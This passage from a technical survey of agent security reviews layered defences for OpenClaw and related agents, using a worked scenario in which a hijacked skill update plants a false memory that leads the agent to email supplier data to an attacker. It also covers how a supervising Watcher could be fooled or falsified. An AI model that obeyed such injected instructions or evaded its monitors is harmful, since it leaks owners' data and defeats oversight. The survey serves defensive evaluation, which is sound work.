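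Restoring memory is harder than deleting files because hostile and useful entries may be mixed together. If the runtime keeps dated copies, the owner can restore the last one made before the bad version of the skill arrived, but loses everything the agent has learned since. If the runtime records the source of each entry, the owner can remove only those linked to the skill, along with any summaries based on them. The owner also has to check old transcripts, because resuming one could bring back a deleted entry, and replace any exposed passwords.

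### One attack through the whole stack

This hypothetical example shows how the requirements depend on one another. On day 1, the owner installs the invoice skill after a clean scan. On day 10, someone who has stolen the publisher's account releases version 2, which adds an instruction to remember that the owner wants a copy of each supplier summary sent to an archive address. The agent uses the skill that afternoon and saves the supposed preference. On day 14, the owner asks for a summary of this month's suppliers, and the agent prepares an email to the attacker's address.

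| Step | What the layer knows | What it must pass on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: installation | The registry knows the hash of version 1, its scan result and its declared capabilities | All three, to the runtime | The runtime cannot recognise a changed skill or limit its powers |
| Day 10: update | The registry knows that the hash and instructions have changed | The changes, to the runtime and the owner | Version 2 inherits the approval of version 1 |
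| Day 10: skill loaded | The runtime knows that the instruction came from version 2 and that the owner asked only for invoice processing | The source and the request, to the check on file writes | Saving the "preference" looks like part of the job |
| Day 10: memory written | The check on file writes knows the file, the time and the new text | A record linking the entry to version 2, stored where the agent cannot edit it | The entry looks like the owner's own preference |
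| Day 14: memory loaded | The runtime knows the entry's recorded source | The source, to the model and the check on outgoing actions | The model treats the entry as a standing instruction |
| Day 14: email prepared | The check on outgoing actions knows the recipient and contents | The owner's request and the source of the address, to the approval prompt | The owner sees a routine email |
| After a refusal | The owner knows that the email was unwanted | A report to the registry, and an order to quarantine the entry | A later session tries again, and other users keep version 2 |

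A single working control would stop the attack at any of several points. The runtime could refuse version 2 until the owner approves it, or block the memory write because the skill never declared that it needed one. A rule that limits recipients to the supplier register would stop the email even if every earlier record were missing, but it would also block a genuine request to send a summary to a new accountant. To tell the two emails apart, the check needs a record of whether the address came from the owner or the skill.

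That knowledge depends on the record made on day 10. If the skill's script writes to the memory file through the shell, a check built into the memory tool won't detect the change or record it. A runtime that withholds only entries marked as untrusted would then load this one. The runtime could prevent this by treating entries with no record as untrusted, but it would then also withhold notes that the owner typed into the file by hand. The owner would have to confirm those notes once, from outside the agent's session.

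## Existing combined designs and what tests of them show

Several projects already combine layers of defence for OpenClaw or similar agents. They include NemoClaw and SeClaw, the two hardened versions of OpenClaw in SafeClawArena. IronClaw, an open-source system, runs untrusted tools in confined containers. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for OpenClaw with three layers of protection. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) outlines the ClawGuard platform, which was still under development in March. The commercial agents Codex and Claude Code also combine sandboxing with automatic review.

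### What each design enforces, and where

The table separates controls that a misled model or a malicious plugin could undermine from those that run elsewhere.

| Design | In the model's context or the runtime | Outside the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, current defaults | Pairing codes, labels on outside content | Nothing during a task, unless the owner turns on the sandbox |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw's own controls | Limits on files, system calls and network connections |
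| SeClaw | Audits of skills and memory, a guard model for inputs, checks on outputs | Optional Docker sandbox |
| IronClaw | Content cleaning, leak detection, policy checks | Containers for untrusted tools, credentials protected on the host side |
| ClawKeeper | Safety rules in the prompt, a plugin that scans and logs | A second agent that supervises the first |
| ClawGuard, as planned | Content cleaning, skill vetting, analysis of the agent's plans | Short-lived containers, monitoring by the operating system |
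| Codex | A second model that reviews requests to leave the sandbox | Sandbox for commands |
| Claude Code | Permission rules, a classifier that reviews actions | Sandbox for shell commands |

OpenClaw's defaults strictly limit who may contact the agent but place few limits on what the agent may do. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, shell commands on the Gateway's machine run without a list of permitted commands or an approval prompt unless the owner chooses a stricter mode. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says this is intentional for an agent with one trusted owner. The same page advises owners to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage. The default does little to limit that damage. If the hidden line in the invoice email led the model to run a command, nobody would be asked to approve it.

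The maintainers also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. They therefore do not count an injection that uses only the agent's default powers as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and message every other agent's sessions on the same Gateway. An owner who gives untrusted mail to a separate reader agent has to narrow this setting too, unless the reader has no tools.

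In its stricter modes, OpenClaw refuses to run a script that has changed since it was approved, and it blocks a command if nobody is available to answer the approval request. Since version 2026.8.1, "always allow" has covered only the same command in the same folder. In the automatic mode, a reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it or pass it to a person. An approved command can still change any file that the host's permissions allow.

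According to Claude Code's documentation, its sandbox restricts shell commands but not the tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages, which run in the main process. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) to run the whole program inside a container or sandbox.

Combining two products does not necessarily combine their protections. OpenClaw can use Claude Code to do its work, but OpenClaw's command policy then overrides Claude Code's, even if OpenClaw's policy is never to ask for approval. OpenClaw's sandbox also doesn't apply to these sessions.

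### What was deployed in March, and what has changed

Niu and colleagues recorded how many of their eleven defences OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NemoClaw 2026.3.11 and SeClaw 0.1.0 each had. They found none fully in place on any of the three platforms.

| Defence | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill signing | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Skill sandbox | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Skill privilege audit | Partial | Partial | Partial |
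| Skill content audit | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Memory integrity | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Configuration lock | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Output leakage detection | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Task context isolation | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Credential vault | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Input sanitization | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Action authorization | Absent | Absent | Partial |

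Owners can switch most of SeClaw's eight partial defences on or off, so two installations may differ a good deal. The defences can also create new weaknesses. SeClaw keeps fuller records of tool calls for auditing, and an agent asked to summarise its logs can repeat passwords from those records. On the tasks that test this, scored from 0 (fully compromised) to 1 (fully secure), SeClaw scored 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.03 with Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash scored higher on the two platforms with fewer defences.

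Readers can check the entry for OpenClaw's configuration lock against OpenClaw's documentation. The agent used to have a tool that could change the Gateway's settings, except those on a hand-written list. According to *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a record in the public vulnerability database OSV, the list did not cover newer settings, so a hijacked model could change how commands ran or where credentials went. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the tool can read settings but has no action for writing them.

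"Absent" is therefore too harsh for the current version, but "partial" would still be fair, because an agent that runs shell commands on the Gateway's machine could probably edit the settings file directly. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator.

OpenClaw has also improved how it installs plugins. OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3* (2026) explains that versions up to 2026.4.1 could install a plugin from ClawHub without enforcing checks that the files were intact. Version 2026.4.8, released a few weeks after the version that Niu and colleagues tested, fixed this. The fix does not replace signing, and OpenClaw's security page for the registry refers users only to audit labels and risk levels.

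The "absent" for memory integrity is also partly out of date, because OpenClaw now withholds memory files that it has recorded as untrusted.

An owner can add a credential vault from outside the platform. In February, Docker (2026) described how to run OpenClaw in a small virtual machine with a network proxy that serves as a vault. Niu and colleagues rated the platforms themselves, so this product does not contradict their table. Docker's examples are keys for AI services, so an owner would need to check whether the proxy can also protect a mailbox password.

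NemoClaw's rating is less certain. Niu and colleagues credit it only with separate user accounts, while *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, published in May, describes the fuller sandbox discussed earlier. The two papers share three authors, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference. The test containers may not have reproduced NemoClaw's full sandbox, in which case its poor results would understate the protection that users get. Even the full sandbox might not have stopped the malicious plugins, which only had to copy credentials into another file on the same disk.

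### Four integrity properties

Counting defences shows what a platform contains, but not what its owner can rely on. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* starts from the result instead. It compares an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent when it turns a request into actions. The paper argues that this requires four properties:

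- **Instruction integrity.** Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user tells the agent to follow an outside document, actions within that permission also count.
- **Data flow integrity.** Sensitive data carries a mark from the moment the agent reads it, including into later sessions, and the system blocks marked data from going to unauthorized destinations.
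- **Judgment integrity.** Irrelevant material does not sway the agent's decisions. An invoice marked "trusted supplier of the year" should get the same scrutiny as one without the slogan.
- **Tool integrity.** Each skill, plugin or script does only what it declares.

An agent has judgment integrity if its decision is unaffected by any addition to the outside data that would not change the correct answer. Formally, J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such addition δ, where q is the user's request, d is the outside data, J(q, d) is the agent's decision and ⊕ means adding δ to the data.

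The paper argues that the four properties together are sufficient because, at any step, an agent is reasoning, constructing an action or executing one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction integrity and data flow integrity protect the construction, and tool integrity protects the execution.

The invoice with a false account number shows a limit to this argument. If the user has told the agent to pay whatever account is listed on the invoice, the user has authorized the payment, and the payment tool works as declared. The account number is relevant to the task, so the agent can use it without violating judgment integrity. Without a data flow rule on where account numbers may come from, all four properties could hold while the money goes to the attacker.

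The paper rates a defence as full if it provably enforces a property and partial if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could bypass. These are its ratings for three of the combined designs, with CaMeL for comparison.

| Design | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
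| SeClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Some of these ratings are debatable. CaMeL's full mark for data flow is too generous, given the gaps Garby and colleagues found in its tagging. NemoClaw's "none" seems too harsh, because its network rules could stop a stolen file from reaching an unlisted server. The paper describes SeClaw as mainly using detection, rules and audits, whereas Niu and colleagues list it as also enforcing control flow and information flow. But "partial" still seems right for SeClaw, because its results against injection were weak.

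IronClaw and SeClaw receive the same ratings but work differently. IronClaw runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly, a format that confines code to a small virtual machine with only the abilities it has been given. That limit applies even if nobody recognises the tool as malicious. A "partial" rating can therefore mean either a firm limit with narrow scope or a detector that often misses attacks.

On these ratings, running CaMeL inside a sandbox like NemoClaw's would cover three of the four properties at least in part. The fourth, judgment integrity, is the hardest to enforce, because an agent asked to assess an email has to read it, even if the system keeps the email away from the component that chooses tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* also notes that data flow rules need someone to write a policy for each tool, which is impractical for a registry with tens of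 thousands of skills. The ratings come from studying the designs rather than attacking them, so they don't show whether two defences would interfere with each other.

### How ClawKeeper works and how it performed

ClawKeeper's skill gives the model written safety rules. The plugin checks for unsafe settings, logs the agent's activity and keeps hashes of three important files to flag unauthorized changes. ClawKeeper's most distinctive part is the Watcher, a separate copy of OpenClaw that only supervises the working agent. If the Watcher classifies an action as dangerous, it signals the working agent to pause and ask the user.

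Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tell an agent to remove its own safety skills. The Watcher runs as a separate process, so an attacker cannot uninstall it by instructing the working agent. But the Watcher gets its information from plugins inside the agent it supervises, and a malicious plugin in that agent's process could perhaps interrupt or falsify that information. If both agents use the same language model, they may also miss the same attacks.

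Running a Watcher on the owner's machine roughly doubles the computing load. A Watcher in the cloud can supervise many agents at once, but it receives the contents of their sessions, which in the invoice example would include the user's mail.

Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on seven types of threat, with ten simple and ten complex cases of each. They compared it with seven open-source security tools for OpenClaw, using the model GLM-5 throughout. Two people reviewed each run. A defence counted as successful if it detected and blocked the threat without harming legitimate functions.

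| Threat | ClawKeeper | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% (ClawSec) |
| Leaked credentials and sensitive data | 85% | 70% (OSPG) |
| Privilege escalation | 85% | 60% (ClawBands) |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% (ClawBands) |
| Configuration tampering | 90% | 65% (SecureClaw) |
| Unsafe settings and known flaws | 85% | 65% (ClawBands) |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% (Clawscan-Skills) |

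ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks. No other tool covered more than three of the seven threats, which supports the argument that single-purpose products leave large gaps. However, with 20 cases per threat, some of ClawKeeper's leads are uncertain. For leaked credentials, it succeeded in 17 cases and OSPG in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't include an undefended agent. GLM-5 may have refused some of the 140 attacks without ClawKeeper, especially blatant ones such as a disguised command to delete every file, so the results don't show how many of the 123 successful defences were due to ClawKeeper.

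The comparison also does not show that three layers work better than one. Liu and colleagues credit the unified architecture for the improvement, but each competing tool ran alone. A fairer comparison would have run several of those tools together, since an owner could install them all for free. Removing ClawKeeper's layers one at a time would have shown whether the Watcher stopped attacks that the skill and plugin missed.

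The success criterion partly measures usefulness, but only during attacks. Liu and colleagues report no separate test on ordinary tasks, so ClawKeeper's benign utility is unknown. An agent can resist every fixed attack and still be nearly useless, as the audited four-defence stack in *DefenseComposer* showed.

The attacks also did not adapt to the defence. In a further test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it learned from up to 100 new cases, but those cases came from the same seven categories and were not changed in response to what it had learned. An attacker who studied the Watcher could look for actions that it classifies as safe, or try to train it to treat a certain kind of request as normal.

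### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for these designs falls into three broad grades. The first is a written description of the architecture, which explains why the design should work. The second is a test by the developers on fixed attacks, which shows that the design can stop the attacks they chose. The third and most demanding is an outside test of all the defences together, against an attacker who adapts to them over many sessions.

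| Design | Best available evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | A blueprint and early prototypes | On paper |
| IronClaw | An outside review of its public design | On paper |
| ClawKeeper | 140 fixed attacks, run by its developers | Developers' test |
| OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SeClaw | 406 fixed attacks in SafeClawArena | Between the developers' test and the most demanding grade |
| Codex, Claude Code | Company tests of reviewers, outside attacks on particular controls | Developers' test, with some outside evidence |

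ClawGuard shows why a plausible architecture needs testing. One of its planned checks compares the model's written reasoning with the agent's actions. An agent that reasons about summarising a file but opens a network connection would trigger an alarm. But if the hidden line in the invoice email convinced the agent that the user's accountant needed the tax folder, the agent's reasoning would match its action of sending the folder, and the check would not trigger an alarm. Other layers might catch the theft, but Ying and colleagues report no tests of any of them.

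IronClaw's place in the lowest grade does not indicate whether its code works. Its containers and host-side credential protection would fill some of the gaps in the March table, but the paper that rates it includes no test attacks against it.

SafeClawArena is stronger evidence than a developer's own test because its researchers did not build SeClaw or OpenClaw. One of them works at NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw, but NemoClaw did poorly, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism. Niu and colleagues have also released the tasks and scoring code so others can repeat the tests. Repeatable tasks make platforms easy to compare, but they don't change when a defence blocks them, and developers can tune later versions of their platforms to pass them.

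Most SafeClawArena tasks also cover only one session. The task format includes a second conversation, after a restart, only for the 20 memory-injection tasks, although one of the paper's case studies describes a skill attack that also continues into a second session. No task follows an installation for weeks while skills are updated, memory accumulates and the owner tires of prompts.

Many studies have tested individual parts of Codex and Claude Code. The products' developers measured how well automatic review works, while outside researchers bypassed sandboxes, forged session records and combined harmless-looking skills into attacks. Several of these studies led to fixes. But testing the reviewer does not show whether the sandbox would contain what the reviewer missed, and forging session records does not show how often a real email could start that attack.

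None of these studies reaches the most demanding grade, so that grade appears to be empty. *LLMail-Inject* and *DefenseComposer* come closest. In *LLMail-Inject*, attackers made thousands of attempts to get past a full set of filters, but the target was a test email assistant without skills or long-term memory. *DefenseComposer* used tailored attacks against whole stacks, but those stacks contained only filters and action checks.

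Such a test would be practical for an open design like SeClaw. An outside team could install one version, use it for ordinary work over several weeks, and let attackers send emails, publish skill updates and revise their methods after each failure. The team would need to record completed tasks as well as breaches, and run an undefended copy alongside for comparison. Because OpenClaw's defaults and tools change often, the team would also need to report the exact version and settings, and repeat at least part of the test after each major release.
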